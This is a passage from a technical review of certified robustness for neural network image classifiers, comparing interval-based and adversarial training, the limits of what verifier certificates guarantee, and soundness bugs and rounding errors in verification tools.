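The headline figures are for different radii, 0.006 for the 1% with interval training and 0.001 for the 94% with adversarial training. If brightness is on the usual scale of 0 to 1, the smallest radius is a quarter of one brightness level (1/255) and the largest is about two levels. At the smallest radius, the figure is 82% even for ordinary training.

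The interval-trained network does no better than the ordinary one at any radius, which suggests that the training had little effect. Deshmukh and colleagues' explanation is that CIFAR-10 images have four times as many inputs as MNIST images, which makes the intervals too wide. But Jovanović and colleagues used interval training on the same dataset and reached a certified accuracy of 29.0% at 8/255, a radius about four times the largest one here. The number of inputs alone therefore can't be the cause.

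Several other features of the set-up could also explain the result. The networks are small and recursive, applying the same layers repeatedly, so intervals can widen with each pass. Deshmukh and colleagues trained the interval version at 2/255 and the adversarial version at 8/255. They describe gradually increasing the weight of the verified loss but don't mention gradually increasing ε, which Gowal and colleagues had found necessary. They also report no interval bounds for the interval-trained network, although the cross-tests on MNIST show that CROWN can miss most of what intervals certify. Their test bounds each class score separately instead of bounding the difference between scores, which makes the margins looser.

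Other figures are hard to reconcile with any sound test. Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so a certified accuracy of 94% would require the adversarially trained network to classify at least 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The adversarially trained networks of Li and colleagues classified between 26% and 66% correctly. Deshmukh and colleagues don't report ordinary accuracy, so their percentages may cover only images the network classified correctly, or may count stable predictions whether or not they were correct.

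With interval training on MNIST, the share of images certified rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. It should fall as the radius grows, because every image that is robust at 0.08 is also robust at 0.01, and a smaller ball normally gives tighter bounds. Sampling error can't account for a 60-point difference in a random sample of 512 images. Until someone explains these figures, the study is weak evidence about which training method is better. At most, it shows that one lightly tuned interval-training recipe failed on an unusual design.

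### When a complete verifier finishes

Those who want to certify any network, however it was trained, can reply that most of these mismatches involve incomplete verifiers. When a complete verifier finishes without a certificate, it has found a counterexample, so the failure is due to the function the network computes, not to a mismatch between the verifier and the training.

The reply is correct for every input on which the verifier finishes, but training affects how often it finishes. Branch and bound takes longer on networks with loose bounds. Li and colleagues estimated in their survey that complete verifiers could handle networks with about 100,000 neurons if the networks were trained for certification, but only about 10,000 neurons and six layers otherwise. Verifiers have improved since, though they still leave some images undecided.

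A fair report therefore gives both the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. The true share of images that are robust and correctly classified lies between the two. The table lists both for networks that Li and colleagues and Jovanović and colleagues tested, with the certified accuracy taken from whichever verifier certified the most images.

| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Under attack | Undecided gap |
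|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 neurons, ε = 8/255 | Adversarial | 33% | 19% | 22% | 3 points |
| CIFAR-10, 50 neurons, ε = 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 31% | 27% | 28% | 1 point |
| CIFAR-10, 200,000 neurons, ε = 8/255 | Adversarial | 66% | 0% | 41% | 41 points |
| CIFAR-10, 200,000 neurons, ε = 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46% | 28% | 31% | 3 points |
| MNIST, convolutional, ε = 0.3 | Adversarial | 98.2% | 11.9% | 91.0% | 79.1 points |
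| MNIST, convolutional, ε = 0.3 | Intervals | 95.9% | 86.8% | 89.7% | 2.9 points |

For the smallest network, the two ranges don't overlap, so the version trained with CROWN-IBP is more robust on these 100 images. For the largest network, the version with certified training has a certified accuracy 28 points higher, but the adversarially trained version has an accuracy under attack 10 points higher. The adversarially trained version could therefore be more robust or much less robust than the other. The MNIST networks can't be ranked either, although a table with only certified accuracies would show a difference of 75 points.

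Better tools can narrow the gap from both sides. A stronger attack lowers the upper limit, and so does every counterexample that a complete verifier finds. Using several sound verifiers can raise the lower limit, because an image counts as certified if any one of them succeeds. The report should name the verifiers and their time limits, because certified accuracy depends on both. It isn't safe to assume that undecided images are robust as often as decided ones. The bounds were loosest or the search took longest on the undecided images, and they may well be the closest to a change of prediction.

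## What certified training costs in accuracy, and what it buys

Certified training leaves a verifier with far fewer undecided images, but the resulting networks make more mistakes on unaltered images. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) call the loss of accuracy unacceptable for many real-world applications. Whether they are right depends partly on what the network gains in return and partly on whether better training could avoid the loss.

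### Three accuracies on one architecture

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method below and tested it on CIFAR-10. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training.

| Training | Ordinary, ε = 2/255 | Under attack | Certified | Ordinary, ε = 8/255 | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.3% | – | – | 91.3% | – | – |
| Adversarial, PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
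| Adversarial, EDAC | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0% | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

The zeros for adversarial training are based on only ten images, and the standard network has no published result under attack. The adversarially trained networks were tested with AutoAttack, a widely used suite of strong attacks, while the others were tested with PGD and the verifier's own search for counterexamples. Mao and colleagues consider the two methods of attack about equally strong.

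At ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP's ordinary accuracy is 12.5 points lower than standard training's and 9.9 points lower than PGD training's. At 8/255, the gaps are 37 and 24 points. The PGD-trained network is also more accurate than MTL-IBP under attack at the smaller radius, and EDAC is more accurate at both, so someone who looked only at measured accuracy would choose adversarial training.

In return, no attack within the threat model can push the MTL-IBP network's accuracy on these images below 64.4%. The PGD-trained network has no such guarantee, but the MTL-IBP network is sure to do better only if a new attack lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 72.4% to below 64.4%. PGD training has held up well against strong attacks so far, so a drop that large seems unlikely, though nobody can rule it out.

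Much of the benefit of certified training is therefore that it makes a network easier to verify, since the PGD-trained network may well be more robust. The IBP network's accuracy under attack is only 0.1 points above its certified accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues estimated that IBP training left about a third as many unstable ReLUs as EDAC did.

### What CTBENCH corrected

Earlier papers often copied results for competing methods from the original publications, although the training schedules, verifiers and time limits differed. For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues put the methods into one library and retuned them all.

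They also found errors in published code for batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch of images. When a batch was too large to process at once, some programs computed these statistics separately for each part. Others used one set of statistics for the attack and another for the ordinary loss, so each training step used two slightly different networks. The new library computes the statistics once, over the full batch. Many published settings also led networks to overfit the training images, which a stronger penalty on large weights reduced.

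Almost every method improved, and the oldest methods often improved most. At ε = 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from 52.9% to 56.0%, while MTL-IBP's rose from 63.2% to 64.4%. MTL-IBP's lead is still large at this radius, but at 8/255 it shrank from 0.5 points to 0.1, which is too small to matter.

### Comparing methods over their whole range

A fair comparison can still mislead if it shows each method at only one setting. At ε = 2/255, the original SABR network has 79.2% ordinary and 62.8% certified accuracy, while the one in *CTBENCH* has 77.9% and 63.6%. Neither is better on both measures, so another method could look better or worse depending on which network it is compared with.

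Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front contains each of its results that no other beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. To find these fronts, they tuned all the important training settings together, including the learning rate, the training radius, the number of epochs over which ε grows, and each method's own trade-off parameter. They trained 300 networks per method and benchmark, in three runs of 100, using a statistical model fitted to earlier results to choose most of the settings. They scored each network with fast incomplete verifiers, then checked the best ones with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

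The table gives the two ends and a middle point of each front. Each pair shows ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, for the seven-layer network design that *CTBENCH* uses.

| Method and radius | Highest ordinary accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, 2/255 | 83.1% / 60.0% | 82.0% / 64.1% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 81.5% / 62.8% | 79.9% / 64.5% | 79.1% / 64.6% |
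| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 79.5% / 54.1% | 77.7% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
| IBP, 2/255 | 75.3% / 54.3% | 71.4% / 55.5% | 69.2% / 56.0% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 59.1% / 28.7% | 58.1% / 31.6% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 58.8% / 32.6% | 55.0% / 34.7% | 51.9% / 35.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 61.4% / 28.7% | 55.1% / 33.8% | 49.7% / 34.8% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 62.2% / 28.3% | 56.9% / 32.8% | 51.0% / 35.4% |

The amount of ordinary accuracy lost for each point of certified accuracy gained varies widely along a front. For SABR at ε = 2/255, moving from the first network to the middle one lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.1 points and raises certified accuracy by 4.1. Moving from the middle network to the last lowers ordinary accuracy by another 2.1 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.4. The middle network's ordinary accuracy is 9.3 points below that of standard training, while the MTL-IBP network in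 *CTBENCH* is 12.5 points below, with almost the same certified accuracy. Some of the accuracy loss that appeared to come from certified training therefore came from the choice of settings.

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP had 5.8 points more ordinary accuracy than IBP at about the same certified accuracy. After the new search, one IBP network has 52.6% ordinary and 35.1% certified accuracy, close to an MTL-IBP network's 54.2% and 35.3%. IBP improved partly because the search kept more of the ordinary loss in training, a term that later papers had dropped.

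The newer methods are clearly ahead at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues say the gains at small radii are larger than people had assumed, because the best results improved, especially in ordinary accuracy. But the older methods' results improved too. In *CTBENCH*, SABR led CROWN-IBP by 10.3 points in ordinary accuracy and 6.5 points in certified accuracy. The lead is 5.6 and 3.2 points if we compare SABR's middle network with CROWN-IBP's most certifiable one.

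All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the settings using the test images, as is common in the field. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, every front at 2/255 was worse. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images. They also trained each network only once during the search, which favours settings that got a lucky run.

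The ranking also depends on how long the user can wait for a proof. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for ε = 2/255 and checked them with CROWN, which doesn't branch. CROWN certified 53.2% of images for IBP, 50.1% for MTL-IBP and 46.3% for SABR. With complete verification, the original papers had reported about 63% for both MTL-IBP and SABR. But the IBP network's ordinary accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 80.0% for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues want future work to focus on networks that take little compute to verify.

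### Certified training as a defence against attacks

Some developers want a network that resists attacks but don't need a proof. De Palma and colleagues tested whether certified training can help these developers too, by tuning it for accuracy under AutoAttack rather than for certified accuracy.

One use of certified training is to speed up adversarial training. Single-step attacks are much faster than PGD, but training against one can suddenly fail, which is called catastrophic overfitting. The network stays robust to the attack it trains on, but its accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, this happened about halfway through training at ε = 8/255 and by the third epoch at ε = 24/255.

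An interval-based term in the loss prevented the failure in both cases. De Palma and colleagues used MTL-IBP and a variant called Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the two losses instead of adding them:

(adversarial loss)^(1 − α) × (verified loss)^α.

They also designed ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less computation. It passes the width of the input interval through the network with every weight replaced by its absolute value and the ReLUs removed, which gives an upper limit on the width of the output intervals. None of these methods reliably prevents the failure. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, MTL-IBP caused it at ε = 12/255, although the single-step attack alone had not.

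The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network after 160 epochs. The single-step method adds random noise to the image before each attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| The same with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
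| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
| IBP | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |

IBP training beats ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 24/255, and its interval bounds certify nearly all of the images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. At this radius, IBP makes the network more robust as well as easier to verify. But 16.7% accuracy is not far above the 10% that guessing would give. At 16/255 the difference between IBP and ten-step PGD is within the margin of error, and at 8/255 PGD leads by almost 11 points.

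Certified training did not beat multi-step PGD on CIFAR-100 in any of these experiments. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes. Depth is another obstacle. Before training, the 18-layer network's interval loss was more than 10 billion times that of the shallower networks, and De Palma and colleagues could not apply pure IBP training to it.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues point out that SABR was slightly more accurate than PGD training under attack at 8/255 (36.1% against 35.9%). But the ten-step PGD network of De Palma and colleagues reached 40.1% at the same radius, so SABR's advantage probably reflects a weak PGD baseline.

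### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Zhang and Sun argue that part of the cost comes from the data, so no training method can remove it. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve:

Bayes error = the average over inputs x of (1 − the probability of the most likely label at x).

It is above zero whenever some inputs could belong to more than one class. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but may show the back of a dog.

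Robustness can make this problem worse because it requires the same prediction throughout a ball. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each example's label evenly over the ball around it. They prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error.

A one-dimensional example shows the two cases. Suppose class A fills the range from 0 to 1 evenly, class B fills the range from 1 to 2 evenly, and both are equally common. Every input has one certain label, so the Bayes error is zero. With ε = 0.1, however, an attacker can push any input between 0.9 and 1.1 across the border at 1. Those inputs are 10% of the total, so no classifier can exceed 90% robust accuracy. After blurring, the two classes overlap between 0.9 and 1.1, and the Bayes error is 2.5%. The loss in robust accuracy is larger because an attacker can cause an error on any input in that range, even where one label is much more likely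 after blurring.

If A ends at 0.9 and B begins at 1.1, a classifier with its boundary at 1 gets every input right, and no attack of size 0.1 can push an input past that boundary. The blurred classes meet at 1 without overlapping, so their Bayes error stays at zero and robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. Mangal and colleagues assume this kind of separation when they require inputs of different classes to be at least 2ε apart. Under that condition, Leino's construction gives a function that is accurate, robust and easy to certify.

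Both arguments can therefore be correct. They rest on different assumptions about whether, and how often, images from different classes come within 2ε of each other. Zhang and Sun calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. They compare this with a best published result of 62.84%, SABR's original figure for ε = 2/255.

There are good reasons to doubt that 67.49% is a firm limit. Nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so Zhang and Sun estimate it by placing a smooth bump of probability around each known image and adding up the bumps. With 3,072 numbers per image and only 5,000 training images per class, the estimated overlap probably depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

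Their formula for the usual definition of certified accuracy can also overstate the loss. In the example with the gap, it gives a loss of 2.8%, although the true loss is zero. Blurring moves some of each class into the gap, and the formula counts those blurred inputs as real ones.

Test results also cast some doubt on the 67.49% figure. AutoAttack left the PGD-trained network in *CTBENCH* with 72.4% accuracy at ε = 2/255. If 67.49% were the limit for every classifier, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples for about 5% of the images, which is possible but a lot for such a strong suite of attacks. Kaulen's best network in the 2026 competition, at 66.04% certified accuracy, would also exceed the limit if a quarter of its undecided images were robust and correctly classified.

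The assumption about separation can be partly tested by computing the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels and comparing it with twice each radius (4/255 and 16/255). If a pair is closer than that, at least one of the two images can't be both robust and correctly classified. Without such a pair, the available images don't show that robustness must reduce accuracy, though images outside the dataset might still be closer together.

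If several people labelled each photograph, their disagreement would give an estimate of how uncertain the labels are. A change of two brightness levels is hard to see, so at ε = 2/255 people should rarely change their answer within the ball. The standard network's 91.3% accuracy suggests that the Bayes error without an attacker is below 9%, much less than the 32.5% loss implied by the limit. Most of that loss would have to come from images that lie very close to another class.

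Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and found 452 images out of 10,000 that none of the six networks could certify. If the networks failed independently, there would be almost no such images. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically difficult, which fits Zhang and Sun's argument. But all six methods train with interval bounds, so they may share a weakness instead. Testing the same images on a network trained without interval bounds, such as one with a bounded Lipschitz constant for the same threat model, would help distinguish these explanations.

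## What a valid certificate tells the user of a deployed model

Users of a network receive an answer and, if the verifier succeeds, a certificate for that answer, no matter how the developer trained the network. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these certificates provide much less security than their name suggests and may amount to "security theater". They worry that users will mistake a proof that an answer is stable for a proof that it is right, though they don't dispute the proofs themselves.

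### A stable answer can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within that radius, although researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. If the current prediction is wrong, the nearest input with a different prediction may be one that the network gets right.

A random classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time is useless, but randomized smoothing can give its majority vote a valid certificate at every input. The certified radius is 0.34 if there are two classes and σ = 0.5.

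Real classifiers also give certified wrong answers. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, one in five answers that smoothing certified at a radius of 0.14 was wrong, even without an attack.

An attacked input can also have a certificate. If the attacker moves a photograph far enough into the region of a wrong class, small further changes won't alter the wrong answer, and a sound verifier may certify that answer. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether an input has been attacked. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii because they often lie near a decision boundary, but no theory guarantees this.

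### Two guarantees against a limited attacker

Mangal and colleagues prove two results that seem to contradict this conclusion. One is the result that certified accuracy on clean data is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Suppose an attacker changes a clean input x by δ, where δ is no larger than ε. By assumption the true label doesn't change within ε of x, so x + δ has the same true label as x. If the network classifies x correctly and the verifier certifies x at radius ε, then

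F(x + δ) = F(x) = the true label of x = the true label of x + δ.

Every clean input that counts towards certified accuracy is therefore still classified correctly after the attack. Averaging over all inputs gives

accuracy under attack ≥ certified accuracy.

For the classifier that ignores its input, this guarantee is weak because its certified accuracy is low.

The other result is about a single input that arrives while the system is in use, when nobody knows its true label. The system runs the verifier on the input x that it receives, and answers only if the verifier certifies x at radius ε. Let x₀ be the original input, before any attack. If the attacker moved it by at most ε, then x₀ lies within ε of x. The certificate covers every input within ε of x, including x₀, so

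F(x) = F(x₀).

The user gets the same prediction as without the attack. Mangal and colleagues conclude that x is not an adversarial example, and the user doesn't need to know x₀ to rely on this.

The two papers are consistent, because "not an adversarial example" here means only that the attacker didn't change the prediction. The original prediction may have been wrong, and the proof doesn't apply to an attacker who moved the input by more than ε. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays the same if the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance.

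### An attacker inside and outside the radius

Suppose the input is a single number, and the true label is A below 2 and B from 2 upwards. The network wrongly predicts A below 0 and B from 0 upwards. The system answers only when the prediction is the same everywhere within distance 1 of the input. The true label is A for every input in the table, before and after the attack.

| Original input | Attacker's move | Input received | Prediction | Distance to the network's boundary | Result for the user |
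|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | A | 1.5 | Correct answer |
| −1.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 | A | 0.8 | No answer |
| −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | B | 0.6 | No answer |
| −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | B | 1.2 | Wrong answer, caused by the attack |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | B | 1.5 | Wrong answer without an attack |

The attacker can change the prediction for the input −0.4 to B by moving it 1.0, but the system then withholds the answer. To turn a prediction of A into a certified B, the attacker has to move the input from below 0 to at least 1, which is always more than the radius. Moving −0.4 by 1.6 is enough, and the user then sees a wrong answer with a valid certificate. The input 1.5 also has a valid certificate, but the network misclassifies it even without an attack.

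The input −1.8 shows a different weakness. Without an attack, the system would answer correctly, because the boundary is 1.8 away. An attacker who moves the input by 1.0 doesn't change the prediction, but brings the input too close to the boundary for a certificate. Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can make a model less useful by causing checks to fail in this way.

To prevent an attack of size ε from making the system withhold a correct answer, the original input must be robust at radius 2ε. Every input within ε of it is then robust at ε, and passes the check if the verifier can certify every robust input. Certified accuracy at ε therefore guarantees the network's accuracy under attack, but not the number of correct answers from a system that withholds uncertified ones. In ImageNet tests by Cohen and colleagues, a smoothed model with σ = 1 had a certified accuracy of 33% at radius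 1 and 19% at radius 2. If that model withheld every answer it couldn't certify at radius 1, an attack of size 1 could reduce its guaranteed correct answers to 19% of images, apart from sampling errors.

### Attackers who don't respect the threat model

Both guarantees assume a limit on the attacker, and a certificate can't show that real attackers will stay within it. Cullen and colleagues work out what happens when the attacker measures changes in a different norm. A certificate that allows each number in a photograph to change by up to 2/255 doesn't cover a change of 3/255 to a single number, even though that change is tiny in Euclidean distance. A Euclidean certificate covers only very small changes to each number if the attacker may alter all of them. A slight rotation can move almost every pixel, so certificates of either kind are unlikely to cover it.

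Mangal and colleagues defend these threat models as a minimum requirement, since a network that fails under imperceptible noise is unlikely to be safe against anything stronger. They also point out that researchers can certify rotations by limiting the angle instead of the pixels. But an attacker who writes a malicious program from scratch has no innocent original input x₀, so "the same prediction as before the attack" has no meaning.

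Cullen and colleagues add that publishing certificates can help attackers, because a certified radius shows where they needn't search. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This can slow an attacker who can make only a few queries, but anyone who has the weights can run the verifier themselves. The recommendation also works against a customer who wants to see the evidence.

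### What has to come from labelled data

The proof for a single input needs no label, but most of the things a user wants to know require further evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed besides certificates |
|---|---|
| No change within ε of this input alters the prediction | None |
| An attacker did not change this prediction | A reason to believe that attackers change inputs by at most ε |
| The system will certify a given share of ordinary inputs | A sample of inputs from deployment, without labels |
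| A given share of certified answers is correct when nobody attacks | A labelled sample from deployment |
| Accuracy under attack will not fall below a given level | A labelled sample from deployment, a limit on the attacker, and true labels that don't change within ε |

Someone has to check whether a model's certified predictions are correct, however the model was trained. Training on a verifier's bounds can raise the share of inputs with a certificate, but it doesn't remove this need. A certificate against tampered training data doesn't remove it either, because it also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

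The size of the sample matters. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. With probability at least 1 − η,

true certified accuracy ≥ measured certified accuracy − √(ln(1/η)/(2n)),

where n is the number of test inputs. For 99% confidence the last term is 1.5 percentage points with 10,000 images and 6.8 points with 500. A measured 66% on 10,000 images therefore guarantees at least 64.5%.

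Certified accuracy on a test set limits the error rate in deployment only if the test inputs are a random sample from deployment and nobody used them to train or tune the network. Many published figures fail the second condition because researchers often use the test images to choose their settings. The first condition can fail later, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Each certificate for a new scan is still valid, but certified accuracy measured on the old scans no longer limits the error rate on the new ones.

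Labelled data can also make certificates more informative than Cullen and colleagues suggest. They argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. But in Zargarbashi and colleagues' results, the share of certified answers that were wrong fell from 20% at a radius of 0.14 to 10% at 0.75. On ordinary images like those, a large radius is some evidence that the answer is right, though it is weaker evidence when an attacker might have changed the image by more than the radius.

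### Bugs in verifiers

Everything so far assumes that the certificate is true, which depends on the software that produced it. Bugs in that software are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult problem. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the result usually stands. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set on vision transformers. No tool had found a counterexample to any of them, but the proofs turned out to be unsound.

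In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test problems whose answers they knew in advance. They trained 26 small networks with planted counterexamples and kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Any claimed proof on the resulting 206 problems must be false. They also included ordinary problems so that developers couldn't assume every network was fragile.

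Three well-known verifiers produced false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, using their usual method of splitting on neurons, each produced ten, all on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29, on transformers and on a network with tanh units. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced none, but neither could handle the transformers. No verifier produced a false proof on the plain ReLU networks without pooling.

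Zhou and colleagues traced the pooling errors to auto_LiRPA, the package that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to compute bounds. The package assumed that the pooling window always moves by its own width. When windows overlapped, it computed bounds for a different network without giving a warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Before the fix, a user who compared the two verifiers would have found that they agreed, because both had the same bug.

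### How the competition handles wrong answers

The verification competition has to score problems without knowing the right answers. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues require the tool that claims a counterexample to provide a valid one. If it does, every tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. Otherwise, the claimed proofs are accepted.

One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, which is a strong reason to be careful. But the penalty applies only when someone finds a counterexample, so a tool that guesses "robust" gains on average if the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16.

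SobolBox, a tool that samples a network's outputs and searches locally for violations, shows how much this rule can miss. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, the tool's developer describes its "proved" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In the 2026 main track, SobolBox received credit for 204 such verdicts, and the organisers counted only two wrong answers or missing counterexamples against it. Five other tools had none. A clean record in the competition is therefore encouraging but doesn't establish soundness.

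In 2026, the organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted a counterexample that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted a slightly different one, and both answers could count as correct. Now the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers can't use the result to penalise a rival's proof.

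### From real numbers to the deployed program

The tolerance exists because computers round numbers. Verifiers usually analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, while the deployed network often uses 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. In that arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, so the order can differ between machines and sometimes between runs.

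Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that proved two verifiers unsound in practice. A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues call the result theoretical soundness, because the bounds are correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can still fail to bound the deployed network's output, and argue that bounding this output takes much more computation.

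Many current tools don't guarantee even theoretical soundness. LeCates and Wu (2026) state in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that their tool, like existing leading verifiers, is sound only if one ignores rounding. For an ordinary network, a developer can reduce the risk of a false certificate by requiring a proven margin well above the likely rounding error, instead of accepting any margin above zero. However, researchers have built networks that deliberately mislead verifiers, so certifying "any network" is a much stronger claim when the user doesn't trust whoever trained it.

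The verifier may also check a different program from the one deployed. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out that developers usually export a network to another file format before verifying it. The exported version can differ from the deployed one, for example in how it pads images or prepares inputs. Suppose the deployed system divides brightness by 0.25 before the first layer, so a change of 2/255 in the photograph becomes 8/255 inside the network. If the verifier applies ε = 2/255 after this step, the proof is correct but covers changes of only 0.5/255 in the photograph, a quarter of the radius the user expects.

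### Proofs that someone else can check

If a verifier supplies a proof that a separate program can check, the user only has to trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that verifiers are too complex to prove correct in practice, but a proof checker can be much simpler.

For the three-ReLU network g from the earlier example, α,β-CROWN had to search for the multiplier β that completes the proof. Given β, a checker only has to confirm that the four on and off cases cover every possibility, that β isn't negative, and that the arithmetic in each case gives a positive bound.

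*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Marabou that records its proof as a tree of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for removing steps that the final proof doesn't need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

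Only a handful of verifiers produce proofs, mostly in their own formats. Marabou, for example, sends its proofs to a built-in checker. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a verifier that writes proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. The paper reports valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

TorchLean puts the checker inside Lean, a system for writing mathematical proofs that relies on a small trusted core. An outside verifier can search for bounds by any method, and Lean then checks them against a precise definition of the network. George and colleagues first tested this on a linear classifier of small digit images. The classifier labeled 349 of 360 images correctly, and Lean confirmed certificates for 318 of them at ε = 0.02, in 0.03 milliseconds per image on average.

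The harder test used 30 problems on fully connected MNIST networks from the competition. Lean confirmed none with interval bounds and six with CROWN's linear bounds, while an unchecked verifier reported 13. Even the six confirmed results depend on the computer's ordinary arithmetic, which Lean's core can't check. TorchLean also includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but one step in designing a controller took about 1,200 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary software.

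These results suggest another reason to train networks for certification. Networks trained with interval bounds can often be certified using those bounds alone, in which case the user can rely on a short calculation instead of a large verifier with thousands of splits.
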